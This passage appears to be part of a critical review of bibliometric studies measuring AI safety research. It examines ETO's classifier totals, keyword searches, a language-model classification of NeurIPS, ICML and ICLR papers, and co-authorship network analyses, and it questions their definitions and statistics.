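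ETO staff applied the definition to the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles, labelling each article as safety research or not. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of the same articles using the same written definition, and agreed with the ETO staff 75% of the time.

The team then wrote 83 rough rules for guessing whether an article was about safety and used the guesses to train a statistical model. In a test, staff had labelled 73% of the articles that the model marked as safety research as such, and the model found 80% of all the articles that staff had given that label. But the articles that staff reviewed came partly from safety-related conferences and workshops, so safety research was probably more common among them than in AI research generally, and the proportion of wrongly marked articles could be higher in the full corpus.

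An article must also be classified as being about AI. ETO trained its model for this step on the subject tags of arXiv papers, and philosophers seldom publish on arXiv. A philosophy article about AI could therefore be excluded before it reaches the safety classifier because it doesn't read like an arXiv paper. ETO has not reported how often this happens.

### Growth and citations

ETO's *Research Almanac*, an online dashboard, publishes the classifier's totals for articles with an English title or abstract. ETO has released three editions of these figures. *The state of global AI safety research* (2024) covers 2017 to 2022, *Still a drop in the bucket* (2025) covers 2018 to 2023, and the 2026 tables cover 2019 to 2024.

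| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
| Safety articles | about 30,000 | about 45,000 | about 56,000 (calculated) |
| Articles with US authors | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| Articles with Chinese authors | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Top-cited articles with US authors | 58% | 44% | 30% |
| Top-cited articles with Chinese authors | 20% | 18% | 16% |

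The 2026 total comes from the country figures, in which the 11,829 articles with US authors made up 21% of all safety articles. "Top-cited" articles are the most cited 10% from each year.

Safety research grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022 and by 312% between 2018 and 2023, but AI research grew too. Both posts put safety at about 2% of AI research. For the 2026 edition, ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, or roughly 10% of AI research. That implies about two million AI articles in total, of which safety would be just under 3%. Safety's share has therefore changed much less than its number of articles. ETO's figure for that share is more than double Toner and Acharya's estimate, mainly because ETO's definition covers many more topics. It is also not comparable with safety's share of papers at the main machine learning conferences,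 the subject of *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, because most AI articles appear elsewhere.

In the 2025 post, ETO reported an average of 28 citations for each safety article, against 16 for AI articles overall. The previous year's figures were 33 and 16. These averages don't show who cited the safety articles, so they don't establish whether mainstream machine learning researchers pay attention to safety. Safety researchers could be citing each other, and doctors could be citing work on explainable diagnosis. ETO's corpus records which articles cite which, so someone with access could count the citations that come from AI articles outside safety.

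A small number of articles also account for most of the citations. In the 2026 edition, articles with US authors averaged 48 citations. The top-cited ones made up 14% of these articles but received about two thirds of the citations, and the rest averaged 18. Citations to AI articles in general may be just as uneven, so comparing medians would better show how often researchers cite a typical safety article. Topics only loosely related to alignment may also explain much of the high averages. Toner and Acharya reported that one early paper on adversarial examples had more than 6,000 citations.

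### The falling American share

The share of safety articles with US authors fell from 40% to 30% and then to 21%. Part of the second drop may come from a change in ETO's data. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes a new system for identifying authors' institutions and countries, which the change log dates to October 2025. The system added more than 3.5 million country affiliations across the corpus but lowered some publication counts by correcting errors. ETO confirmed that the 2026 edition uses the new affiliations.

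The ranking of institutions changed at the same time. The 2025 post ranked Google first among producers of safety articles, followed by Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. The 2026 edition ranks Google seventh, although the two editions share five of their six years of data. Replacing one year is unlikely to account for a drop that large.

The earlier drop from 40% to 30% came before the new system, so the system can't have caused it, and ETO's change log lists no obvious cause. But this drop is also too big to plausibly reflect a change in who does the research. The 2024 edition implies about 12,000 articles with US authors, and the 2025 edition about 13,500. The growth rate in the 2024 post suggests that there were about 2,200 safety articles in 2017, perhaps 900 of them with US authors. If the records for 2018 to 2022 had stayed the same between editions, 2023 must have added about 17,000 articles,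 only about 2,400 (14%) of them with US authors. A fall from around 40% to 14% in a single year is hard to believe, so ETO's records for earlier years probably changed too.

Missing affiliations are another problem. According to ETO's *Documentation* of the Almanac, an article with no known affiliation counts towards the world total but not towards any country. In the 2026 edition, the totals for the ten most productive countries add up to about 31,800 articles, even with articles by authors in two of those countries counted twice. That leaves at least 24,000 safety articles not counted towards any of the ten. Other countries could account for all of these only if about 26 of them each published as much as Japan, which ranks tenth. A large part of the 24,000 therefore probably have no known affiliation, which makes every country's share too low.

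Affiliation data may be getting less complete. Jahn (2025), in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, examined reports that fewer OpenAlex articles had affiliations after a new version came out in November 2025. He thought the most likely reason was that publishers had supplied too little information, though technical problems in the new version also seemed to contribute. Since OpenAlex is one of the corpus's sources, the drop could have further lowered the shares in the 2026 edition.

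Comparing countries within one edition avoids the changes between editions. In the 2026 edition, the number of safety articles with US authors grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, the slowest growth among the ten leading countries, compared with 365% for China and 139% for Germany. The US share has therefore probably fallen, unless US affiliations are missing from recent articles unusually often. The fall from 40% to 21% greatly overstates any decline the data can support.

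The country figures are more useful for comparing safety with the rest of AI research. For 2017 to 2022, ETO's *The state of global AI research* attributed 18% of all AI articles to the United States and 25% to China. Their shares of safety research over the same years were 40% and 12%. The gap suggests that safety research was unusually concentrated in American institutions, though the restriction to English-language articles may affect the two sets of figures differently.

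### The leading institutions and topics

Carnegie Mellon University published the most safety articles in the 2026 edition, with 646, followed by Tsinghua University in Beijing with 588. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley come next, and then Google with 363. These are among the largest centres of AI research overall. Their ranking is only weak evidence that safety research is part of machine learning, because an institution that publishes thousands of AI papers will probably publish many on any broad AI topic. The proportion of each institution's AI research that is about safety would be more informative.

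The list of companies shows more clearly what the broad definition captures. Microsoft, IBM, Amazon, Tencent, Alibaba and Meta follow Google, and Robert Bosch, a German maker of car parts and appliances, comes next with 93 articles. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies most associated with alignment, are not in the top ten. Either the corpus has fewer than 76 safety articles from each of them, or it records their affiliations poorly. Both also publish some research on their own websites, which a corpus of journal, conference and preprint articles would miss.

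In its 2024 post, ETO picked out five prominent and fast-growing clusters, on data poisoning (tampering with training data to make a model learn the wrong thing), algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Research on fairness and gender bias is usually considered AI ethics, so ETO's totals can't show how separate AI safety is from AI ethics. None of the five clusters is mainly about making a system pursue the goals people intend.

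Under this definition, safety research looks like part of computer science, with the same leading institutions and several of its standard topics. The definition makes that result very likely because it includes most work on making AI systems reliable but little conceptual work. A narrower definition could select work by different authors, but ETO's published totals don't separate alignment from the other topics.

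### Searching for words instead

The older way to build a corpus is to search a database for chosen keywords. ETO's *New features* calls this approach "brittle", because a search may omit an important word or researchers may change the words they use. ETO's own safety classifier partly shares this weakness, since 69 of its 83 rules look for particular words, text patterns or dates. But it combines many such clues, so an article can qualify without containing any particular phrase.

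Juric, Sandic and Brcic made an early attempt in *AI safety* (2020), searching Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for work published from 1985 to 2019. They wrote a query for each topic and adjusted it until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant. They found that activity had increased significantly since 2015, mostly because of interpretability. Value alignment remained a small topic, although they considered it the most important one in the long term.

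They checked whether the search results were relevant, but not how many relevant papers the search had missed. The value alignment query required "value alignment" or "alignment problem", and also the words "artificial" and "ethics". It would exclude a technical paper on inferring human preferences that never mentioned ethics, so it favoured papers that discussed alignment in moral terms. They counted papers on superintelligence and existential risk as AI ethics, even if the papers' authors used another label. The interpretability query required only "artificial intelligence" and either "interpretable" or "interpretability", so it returned many applied papers. Fuzzy systems and decision trees, two older techniques, were each keywords of roughly 1,000 papers.

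Juric and colleagues also listed the most common journals for technical safety and for AI ethics, and the two lists share no journals. *Expert Systems with Applications* led the technical list with 249 papers, while the ethics list included *Minds and Machines* and *Ethics and Information Technology*, where philosophers publish. The team had sorted the papers by query before listing the journals, and the ethics query searched for phrases such as "machine ethics". The lack of overlap would be stronger evidence that engineers and philosophers work on safety separately if a single search had returned both sets of papers.

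*Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) used a single Scopus search for titles, abstracts and keywords containing "AI safety" or "safe AI", and analysed 608 documents from 1995 to June 2025. Of these, 445 were from 2019 to 2024, compared with roughly 56,000 in ETO's corpus for the same years. Most of the difference comes from papers on robustness, bias or explainability that use neither phrase. The search also missed papers that discuss only "alignment".

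Their leading names are very different from ETO's. The University of Louisville and the University of Oxford tied for first with 25 documents each. The most frequent author, also with 25, was Roman Yampolskiy, a Louisville computer scientist who writes about the dangers of superintelligence. A search for the phrase thus favours people who describe their work as AI safety, and one productive author can put a university at the top of the list. The search also returns some irrelevant papers, such as a review of methods for estimating the state of aircraft batteries, which was the fifteenth most cited document.

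Philosophy is much more visible in this corpus than in ETO's rankings. *Philosophical Studies*, a general philosophy journal, published 12 of the articles, compared with 17 papers from NeurIPS. A single special issue could account for most of the 12, but they show that some philosophers address AI safety by name in their own journals. Azmi and colleagues found 77 documents, about one in eight, in publications that Scopus classes as arts and humanities. Three quarters were in computer science publications. Scopus can give a publication several subjects, so some documents were in both groups.

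Azmi and colleagues also reported that less than 7% of co-authored papers joined computer scientists with ethicists or legal scholars, and that technical and governance-oriented clusters had less than 10% "cross-referencing". These percentages are too uncertain to use as measures of how far apart technical and other safety research are, because the researchers don't explain how they determined each person's discipline or measured references between clusters. They mainly used the mapping program VOSviewer to draw networks of keywords and co-authors, which don't show who cites whom. They also give two different totals for citations, 3,971 and 6,071.

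## Safety papers at the main machine learning conferences

ETO's totals cover all AI research, including articles in medicine and engineering that few machine learning researchers read. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 study posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, looked only at the three conferences where those researchers usually publish. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. The model marked 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety research.

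If alignment is part of machine learning, alignment papers should appear at these conferences. The study tests this, although it counts all safety research, not just alignment. The team did not analyse citations and had no philosophy papers for comparison, so the study's only evidence about ties to philosophy is the subjects of the papers it found.

### How the model sorted the papers

The language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each paper's title and abstract and put the paper in one of four classes:

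- AI safety, meaning work on misalignment and on the most advanced ("frontier") systems
- truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains and used a seven-point rubric to score how central safety was to the paper. Counting just the highest-scoring papers would show how much of the total is only loosely about safety.

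The team revised its instructions to the model until the results seemed fair by its own criteria. It published the instructions and the model's explanation for each paper so that readers can check individual decisions. But it did not report in its write-up how often the model agreed with human readers. Some disagreement is likely, since ETO's human labellers agreed with each other only 75% of the time.

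The model marked nine of the 2,701 papers from 2019 as safety research, so it wrongly accepted at most 0.3% of that year's papers. At that rate, errors would account for at most about 40 of the 999 safety papers counted for 2026. The error rate may have risen since 2019, though, because many more papers now use words such as "alignment" to describe ordinary improvements to language models.

It is harder to tell how many papers the model wrongly left out. Adversarial examples were already a popular subject at these conferences in 2019, but the model put only nine papers in the safety class, so it must have put most papers on adversarial examples in other classes. The team may have intended this, because a paper about fooling an image classifier concerns neither misalignment nor a frontier system. But the safety class therefore favours papers about frontier systems, which hardly existed in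 2019.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a similar method on 378 publications by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For each publication, a language model used only the title to estimate the probability that it concerned safety, capabilities or something else. The analysis then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no. Unrounded probabilities for the conference papers would show how many of the 2,328 were borderline.

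### Growth from 2019 to 2026

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The share of accepted papers that are about safety grew 25-fold in seven years. About 91% of the safety papers date from 2024 or later, so totals for the whole period mostly reflect the last three years.

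The jump between 2023 and 2024 fits the timing of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Researchers need months to run experiments and write a paper, and peer review takes several more. 2024 was the first year in which every conference's submission deadline fell well after the release.

The 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS, which takes place at the end of the year. This probably makes little difference, since the team found similar shares at all three conferences. If safety's share is still rising, the full-year figure could be slightly higher.

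A count of accepted papers can't show whether researchers submitted more safety work or reviewers became more willing to accept it. Acceptance rates for all papers stayed between 20% and 30%, but the team did not report a separate rate for safety papers. ICLR makes rejected submissions public, so someone could run the same classifier on them to see whether safety papers are accepted more or less often than others. A rising acceptance rate for safety papers would be good evidence that mainstream reviewers had come to value the subject.

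### What the papers are about

Interpretability is the largest subdomain, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming (286), in which researchers attack a system to find its weaknesses. These four make up 73% of the safety papers. Adversarial robustness was the largest subdomain from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

Alignment training and scalable oversight are the subdomains closest to alignment. Scalable oversight, with 164 papers, is the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks that people find hard to check. Together the two account for 621 papers, or 27% of the safety papers and 1.1% of all papers the conferences accepted. Even this may be too high a count of alignment papers, since some of the training papers may be meant only to make chatbots follow instructions better.

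Very few of the safety papers are close to philosophy. The subdomains most likely to include such papers are agent foundations, which deals with the theory of goal-directed systems (27 papers), strategy and forecasting (8), and AI welfare, which concerns whether AI systems have interests that matter morally (2). These 37 papers make up 1.6% of the safety papers. The number close to philosophy could be lower, because some of the work on agent foundations is probably mathematics with little philosophical argument.

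It could also be higher, because the model gave each paper only one class and one subdomain. A paper that analysed the concept of deception and then tested language models for it would probably count under "scheming and deception". A paper about the moral principles a system should follow might be classed as ethics and fairness, and so not count as safety.

Kirchner and colleagues, who included the Alignment Forum, found much more theory. Their foundations cluster held 988 of 3,201 texts (31%), compared with about 1% for agent foundations at the conferences. The categories differ, and the field has changed since 2022, but the gap is so wide that the choice of venue probably explains much of it. Conceptual work may now also be able to enter NeurIPS as position papers, which argue for a view and need not report an experiment. The NeurIPS *2026 Conference* page lists a separate call for them,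 and future counts could report them separately.

Some experimental safety topics are nearly absent too. The study found nine papers on AI control, which designs safeguards meant to hold even if a model tries to get around them. It found five on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw so that researchers can study it. These counts may miss some work because each paper received only one label, and a control paper could easily be labelled as monitoring, which had 53 papers. The team also warned that much safety research appears only in workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts. They presented the study as a measure of how far safety has entered wider AI research, not as a survey of the whole safety field.

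### Links to safety organisations and funders

The team also checked which safety papers had links to safety organisations, training programmes or funders. It compiled a list of these groups and searched for their names on each paper's first page and in its acknowledgements. A language model then checked whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgement or only a passing mention. Of the roughly 2,300 papers whose full text the team could retrieve, about 600 had a confirmed link to at least one group on the list.

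For each linked paper, the team named a primary organisation, which it presumed had led the work. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, came first with 48 papers, followed by Mila, a machine learning institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. This ranking depends on how the team assigned credit. A company counted as primary only if its authors led the paper, while a fellowship could qualify through the acknowledgements alone, and the team said it was more lenient with Mila than with companies. If every paper with at least one affiliated author counts, Google DeepMind comes first with 107, followed by OpenAI with 74 and Anthropic with 51.

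Among funders, Open Philanthropy appeared in the acknowledgements of 120 papers. The Long-Term Future Fund was a distant second with ten.

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a listed organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16%. The team concluded that the dedicated safety organisations are publishing more, but that most of the growth comes from researchers outside them. Papers without a link rose from four to 804, which supports this conclusion for the period as a whole.

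The 2019 percentage is almost meaningless because a single paper would move it by 11 points, so the study's totals give a better baseline. Subtracting the 2019 and 2026 papers from the study's 600 linked papers leaves about 445 from 2020 to 2025, or about a third of the roughly 1,320 safety papers from those years. Only 206 of those safety papers date from 2020 to 2023. Even if all 206 were linked, about 240 of the 1,114 papers from 2024 and 2025 must have been too, or at least 21%. The linked share therefore seems to have fallen in 2026, regardless of the 2019 figure.

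Missed links could account for some of the fall. The team estimated that it overlooked around 10% of affiliations, for example where authors thank a mentor deep in an appendix. If it missed the same proportion every year, correcting for this would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%, and would raise earlier shares too. Errors that grew over time would matter more. New safety organisations may be missing from the list, and authors leave out affiliations and funders when they submit a paper for anonymous review, so any 2026 paper that the team read in its anonymous version would have seemed unlinked. But the team would need to have missed more than half of the linked 2026 papers for that year's true share to equal the 2020 to 2025 average of a third.

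It is harder to decide who counts as an outsider. Google DeepMind and Mila are on the list, but both do a lot of machine learning research unrelated to safety, so a link to them does not make someone part of a separate alignment community. Even a fellowship is becoming a weaker sign of belonging to that community. *Joseph Miller's Shortform* observes that machine learning researchers who care very little about safety are often interested in joining MATS, because such programmes have become a route to prestigious jobs. Conversely, a doctoral student who has read the Alignment Forum for years would count as an outsider if her university paid for her work.

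*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes one side in a long-running dispute over how much outsiders contribute. A commenter on the post guessed that researchers connected to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much alignment research, did about 70% of the work when weighted by its value. The conference study can't settle the dispute because it weights every paper equally. But it shows that by 2026 most safety papers at these conferences came from people with no visible tie to the listed organisations, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the field is closed.

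### Why the share differs from ETO's 2%

ETO put safety at about 2% of AI research, while the share in the conference study reached 8.3%. Over similar periods, the gap is much smaller and the conference share is the lower of the two. ETO's figure was an average for 2018 to 2023, and the conferences' average for 2019 to 2023 was 0.9%. For 2019 to 2024, ETO's newer data imply a share of just under 3%, while the conferences accepted 585 safety papers out of 31,566, or 1.9%.

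One would expect the conference team's narrower definition to give a lower figure. The team put most work on explainability, bias and fairness in two neighbouring classes rather than with safety, while ETO's *How we define AI safety* counts much of it as safety. Adding those classes to the safety papers would bring the two definitions closer, and the team's published data should make this possible.

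The definitions would still differ. ETO is less likely to accept papers on public policy, which the conference study counts as a subdomain of safety, or papers that stress improved scores on benchmarks (standard tests). Papers of the latter kind are common at machine learning conferences, where a new method for attacking or defending a model usually has to beat earlier ones.

The two studies also calculate the share of safety papers from very different totals. ETO's figures imply about two million AI articles for 2019 to 2024, more than 60 times the number of papers the conferences accepted. The conferences' 585 safety papers would make up about 1% of ETO's safety articles even if ETO had classified them all as safety. ETO's share therefore mostly reflects research published elsewhere, and it could stay low even if safety became a major subject at the three conferences.

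Language models, the subject of current safety research, may be one reason for the conferences' recent lead. ETO counted more than 130,000 English-language articles on large language models from 2019 to 2024, or about 6.5% of the AI articles in its data. The share is probably much higher at the conferences.

### Two explanations for the rise

The growth in the number of safety papers could mean that machine learning researchers have taken up problems that alignment researchers raised, or that they are doing much the same work as before and describing it as safety. The first explanation could be true of some subjects and the second of others.

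Relabelling is most plausible for subjects with a long history in machine learning. Researchers were studying how to attack neural networks and explain their decisions well before they worked on chatbots. Interpretability, adversarial robustness and red-teaming together make up 53% of the safety papers. The border between interpretability and explainable AI is especially uncertain, but the study counts interpretability as safety and puts explainable AI in another class. If researchers started to prefer the word "interpretability", the safety count would rise even if their work stayed the same.

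Relabelling does not explain the newer subjects well, because scalable oversight, dangerous-capability evaluations, scheming and deception, control, and model organisms have few obvious predecessors in ordinary machine learning. These subjects account for 267 papers, or 11% of the safety total, and the team reports that several grew from almost nothing. They are the study's best evidence that the conferences have taken up alignment's own problems, though on a much smaller scale than the headline figure suggests.

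The motives behind a paper don't settle whether it is alignment research. *You should go to ML conferences*, a LessWrong post, describes parts of alignment and safety as "now completely mainstream" and estimates that safety concerns partly motivate hundreds of papers. But an author can mention safety in an introduction without changing the research. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* gives its author's impression that most of the papers in the database exist to advance academic careers, not to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Yet a researcher who wants to advance a career can still work on a real alignment problem.

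The database's author started with about 350 safety papers and found roughly 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. The language model Claude confidently classified about 3,000 of these as safety research. The other 5,000 or so were not clearly about safety, so their citations could mean that alignment research has influenced machine learning more widely. But if the starting list included papers on popular techniques, such as training with human feedback, many researchers may have cited those papers only because they used the techniques.

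The conference team's data could test this better. If relabelling explains the rise, papers on explainable AI and reliability should have lost roughly the share that safety gained. Safety papers might also have scored lower on average for how central safety is to them, because authors would have added a mention of safety to work on other subjects. Both checks can be done with only the yearly totals for the other classes and the scores the model has already assigned.

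Another test would be to take 2019 papers on explaining or attacking neural networks, rewrite their abstracts in the vocabulary of 2026 and run the classifier again. If it then labelled many of them as safety papers, it would be responding to language more than to content. Removing every mention of safety from recent abstracts would test the same thing in reverse.

Authors' earlier publications and reference lists would show whether the research itself had changed. A researcher who used to improve image classifiers and now studies how to supervise a system more capable than its supervisor has moved to a new problem. But if someone has published on the same technique since 2018 and still cites the same papers, they have probably changed only how they describe their work.

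## Who writes with whom: two co-authorship networks

By 2026, most safety papers at the main machine learning conferences had no visible link to a safety organisation. Co-authorship data can show whether the people who wrote these papers work with established safety researchers, which paper counts can't. Two teams have mapped networks of safety researchers and their co-authors. One team, two doctoral students in the social sciences, studied how universities, companies and non-profits work together on AI safety. The other, Roytburg and Miller, studied how often AI safety researchers work with AI ethics researchers. Neither team compared safety researchers with other machine learning researchers or with philosophers.

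### A network of 200 chosen papers

In 2026 Thieser and a fellow student posted their co-authorship network on LessWrong and asked readers to check the papers behind it. It draws on 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. The students wanted the papers that practitioners see as the field's canon, so they chose them by hand, without defining AI safety. They began with landmark papers, then followed discussions on X, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and searched Google Scholar for work by prominent researchers. They checked their selection against four reading lists, including a Harvard syllabus and the references in a textbook by Dan Hendrycks.

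The students linked every two authors of a paper and gave each link a weight of 1/√(*n* − 1), where *n* is the paper's number of authors. This only partly limits the influence of papers with many authors. A two-author paper creates one link with a weight of 1, while a ten-author paper creates 45 links with a weight of a third each, for a total of 15. The students credit the formula to the physicist Mark Newman, but his best-known version divides by *n* − 1 itself, which gives each author a total weight of 1 from a paper, however many co-authors there are. The difference matters here because the 200 papers have at least nine authors on average.

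More than 95% of the authors belong to a single component, which means a chain of co-authors connects any two of them. The students took this as a sign of a densely connected community, but a large component can be sparse. In the invented example, all six authors form one component even though only one link joins the two trios.

The way the students found papers also made a large component likely. Searching for a prominent researcher's other work turns up papers that share an author with one already on the list, so each new paper is already connected to the network. Roytburg and Miller chose not to gather preprints from arXiv partly because they thought this kind of search would distort their results.

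The students found that authors who appear in the corpus with more than one affiliation make up less than 10% of all authors but more than 60% of those above the 75th percentile of betweenness centrality, which measures how often someone lies on the shortest paths between others. Most of these authors had changed jobs in mid-career, rather than moving from graduate school to a company or non-profit after their first papers. The students concluded that a small group of people, often with experience in both universities and companies, holds the network together.

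The two percentages are compatible only if far fewer than a quarter of the authors are above the 75th percentile. Ten percent of 1,815 is about 181 people. If they make up more than 60% of a group, the group has at most about 300 members, or 17% of all the authors. This is probably because most authors have a betweenness of zero. Someone with only one paper in the corpus always scores zero, because all of that person's co-authors are already linked to each other. If more than three quarters of the authors score zero, the 75th percentile is zero, and only people with a positive score are above it.

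This would also account for part of the result. An author needs at least two papers in the corpus to score above zero, and usually needs two to appear with different affiliations. Authors with one paper, who are probably the majority, would therefore be in neither group. People with several affiliations would look unusually central even if changing jobs had no effect on whom they wrote with. The students found the same pattern at every percentile they used, but that doesn't solve this problem. A fairer test would compare only authors with two or more papers, those who changed affiliation against those who did not.

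### Universities and companies

The students drew another network in which the points are institutions, and two institutions are linked if they share a paper. The link's weight is ln(1 + *a* × *b*), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of authors from each institution, so the link is stronger when both contribute many authors. Five authors from each give a weight of 3.3, while nine from one and one from the other give 2.3. About 96% of the institutions are in one connected component.

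Leading universities ranked highest in eigenvector centrality, which gives an institution a high score if its partners are well connected. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had the most papers but ranked much lower, and the students inferred that these companies work more insularly. This inference is reasonable because a paper written entirely by one company's staff adds no links to the network. However, the students acknowledged in the comments that universities could look more central than they are if people in fellowship programmes list a university as their affiliation.

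The students also reported an assortativity of 0.087 for type of institution. This score is 1 if every link joins two institutions of the same type and 0 if such links are only as common as chance would make them. For example, if 40% of links would join institutions of the same type by chance, a score of 0.087 means that about 45% do. Whether an institution is a university, a company or a non-profit therefore has little effect on which institutions it works with.

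The students described AI safety as a "trading zone" where institutions of different types exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy while keeping their independence. They saw the low assortativity as support for this, but it would also be low in a unified field where nobody cared what type of institution a co-author came from. Author lists also don't record exchanges of money or computing power. The separate clusters of university and company researchers in the network of individual authors are better evidence for a trading zone, though the students gave no figure for how separate they are.

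### Objections to the choice of papers

Several readers thought the corpus was too small. One noted that the MATS fellowship alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and guessed that adding those listed by similar programmes would bring the total to between 400 and 500. Another advised the students to relax their standards, build a much larger corpus and report whether the results changed. The students agreed that this would be an important check and said they planned to do it eventually. They had considered fixed criteria at the start, but feared that keywords would distort the picture of a fragmented field with contributors from many disciplines.

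The commenter josh l objected that the corpus reflects what LessWrong and a few academics treat as canon, and asked the students to state this criterion openly. He also suggested analysing citations, noting that around 5,000 papers cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Thieser replied that every hand-picked sample reflects someone's opinions, and asked which people or institutions would balance the corpus. She said the students had seriously considered citations but had found no convincing way to adjust the counts for a paper's age, and that they were more interested in who works together than in who influences whom.

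The students could partly test how much the choice of papers affects the results by redrawing the network many times, each time leaving out a different random fifth of the papers. If universities and authors with several affiliations stayed central, the results would not depend on a few papers. The test would not reveal a bias shared by the whole list, such as a lack of papers by machine learning researchers whom LessWrong readers don't follow.

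One reader wanted to see the same maps for research that makes AI systems more capable. Thieser replied that they did want a comparison and had been considering another area of computer science, or a technology with strong ties to industry, such as the design of incentives in blockchain systems. She thought capabilities research would make a richer story, but a more distant field would better show whether AI safety's position between institutions is unusual. Capabilities research would be the better choice for finding out how close safety is to mainstream machine learning, because some people would appear in both networks and counting them would measure the overlap directly.

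The students promised a revised network but don't seem to have published one. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, an abstract for a sociology conference in August 2026, probably comes from the same project. It combines a network of hand-picked safety papers with an analysis of safety experiments and a study of job advertisements. The abstract describes AI safety as "a space between fields" and repeats the claim that researchers with "hybrid credentials" connect universities and companies. It gives no new figures and mentions no comparison field.

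### Labelling authors by keyword

To build their corpus, Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 venues between 2020 and 2025. Four of the venues are general AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI) and five publish research on language processing. The other three are FAccT, AIES and SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The researchers kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, which left 11,831. They then used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to filter these by title and abstract, which reduced the total to 6,442.

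Keywords alone would have been a poor filter. In a test on 225 papers, they found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but their false positive rates were 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. The language model removed many of these false positives. Two people checked 120 of its decisions; one agreed with it on 109 and the other on 113. The appendix gives the two checkers' agreement with each other as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, but 0.925 is just 111 divided by 120, so the corrected figure is probably lower.

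The model's instructions define AI safety as the technical work of making advanced systems robust, reliable and likely to behave as intended. This includes alignment, interpretability and robustness. They define AI ethics as work on the "societal, moral, and philosophical implications of AI", from biased hiring software to the moral status of AI systems. Some philosophy could therefore count as AI ethics, but both groups consist of people who write for computer science conferences.

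The researchers then used the same keywords to label each paper. A paper that matched only safety keywords was "pure" safety, one that matched only ethics keywords was "pure" ethics, and the rest were mixed. They labelled authors in the same way, using all of each person's papers. The network includes only authors with at least two papers, because the other 78% would have made it too sparse to analyse.

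| | Safety | Ethics | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 | 6,442 |
| All authors | 9,634 | 7,264 | 3,792 | 20,690 |
| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 | 4,564 |

Some keywords are poor indicators of a paper's subject. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", which can easily appear in a paper on fairness. "Transparency" is an ethics keyword, while "AI transparency" and "interpretability" are safety keywords. The language model had already assigned one of the two fields to every paper it accepted, and those answers would probably have made better labels.

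Fewer than one paper in ten is mixed, but 51% of authors with two or more papers are, meaning that they have written about both subjects according to the study's labels. If each author's papers were drawn at random from the corpus, 59% of authors with exactly two papers would be mixed, and 81% of those with three. Authors tend to stay on one side more than chance would predict. Still, the 51% figure is hard to reconcile with two communities that rarely meet, unless many of the mixed labels are mistakes caused by words such as "testing".

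### How separate the two groups are

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of links in the author network are within a group, a measure called homophily. Of the links that involve a safety author, 73.5% go to another safety author. The equivalent figure for ethics authors is 68.2%.

The study doesn't explain how it treated the mixed authors, but these percentages suggest that the calculation had only two groups. Suppose that out of every 100 links, about 47 join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 join one of each. Safety authors then keep 47 of their 64 links inside the group and ethics authors keep 36 of their 53, which matches the published percentages apart from rounding. Overall, 83 of the 100 links stay inside a group. The study reports the same kinds of percentages for ten networks, some of authors and some of papers. In all ten, the overall figure calculated this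 way from the two group figures is within about a tenth of a percentage point of the published one.

The researchers also can't have simply dropped the mixed authors. Pure safety authors' papers matched only safety keywords and pure ethics authors' papers only ethics keywords, so the two groups can't share a paper. With only pure authors, homophily would be 100%. The researchers probably placed each mixed author on the side that person leaned towards, or defined safety and ethics authors more loosely than they describe. Either way, the 83.1% can't consist only of links between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", although the researchers write that it does.

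If the same links joined authors at random, about 51% would fall within a group, because safety authors have about 55% of the link ends and ethics authors about 45%. The observed share was 83.1%. The researchers also tested the separation against networks with shuffled labels and networks with redrawn links, and both times found it greater than expected by chance.

However, the 51% baseline is too low, because authors' labels are based partly on the same papers that link them. Suppose every author has two papers, and a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics. Authors with one of each are labelled by another toss. An author's label then matches the subject of any one of their papers 75% of the time. Two people who share one paper get the same label if both match it or neither does, which happens 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Homophily would be well above 50% even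 though subject had no effect on who wrote with whom. Shuffling the authors' labels doesn't correct for this. A better null model would shuffle the papers' labels and then work out the authors' labels again.

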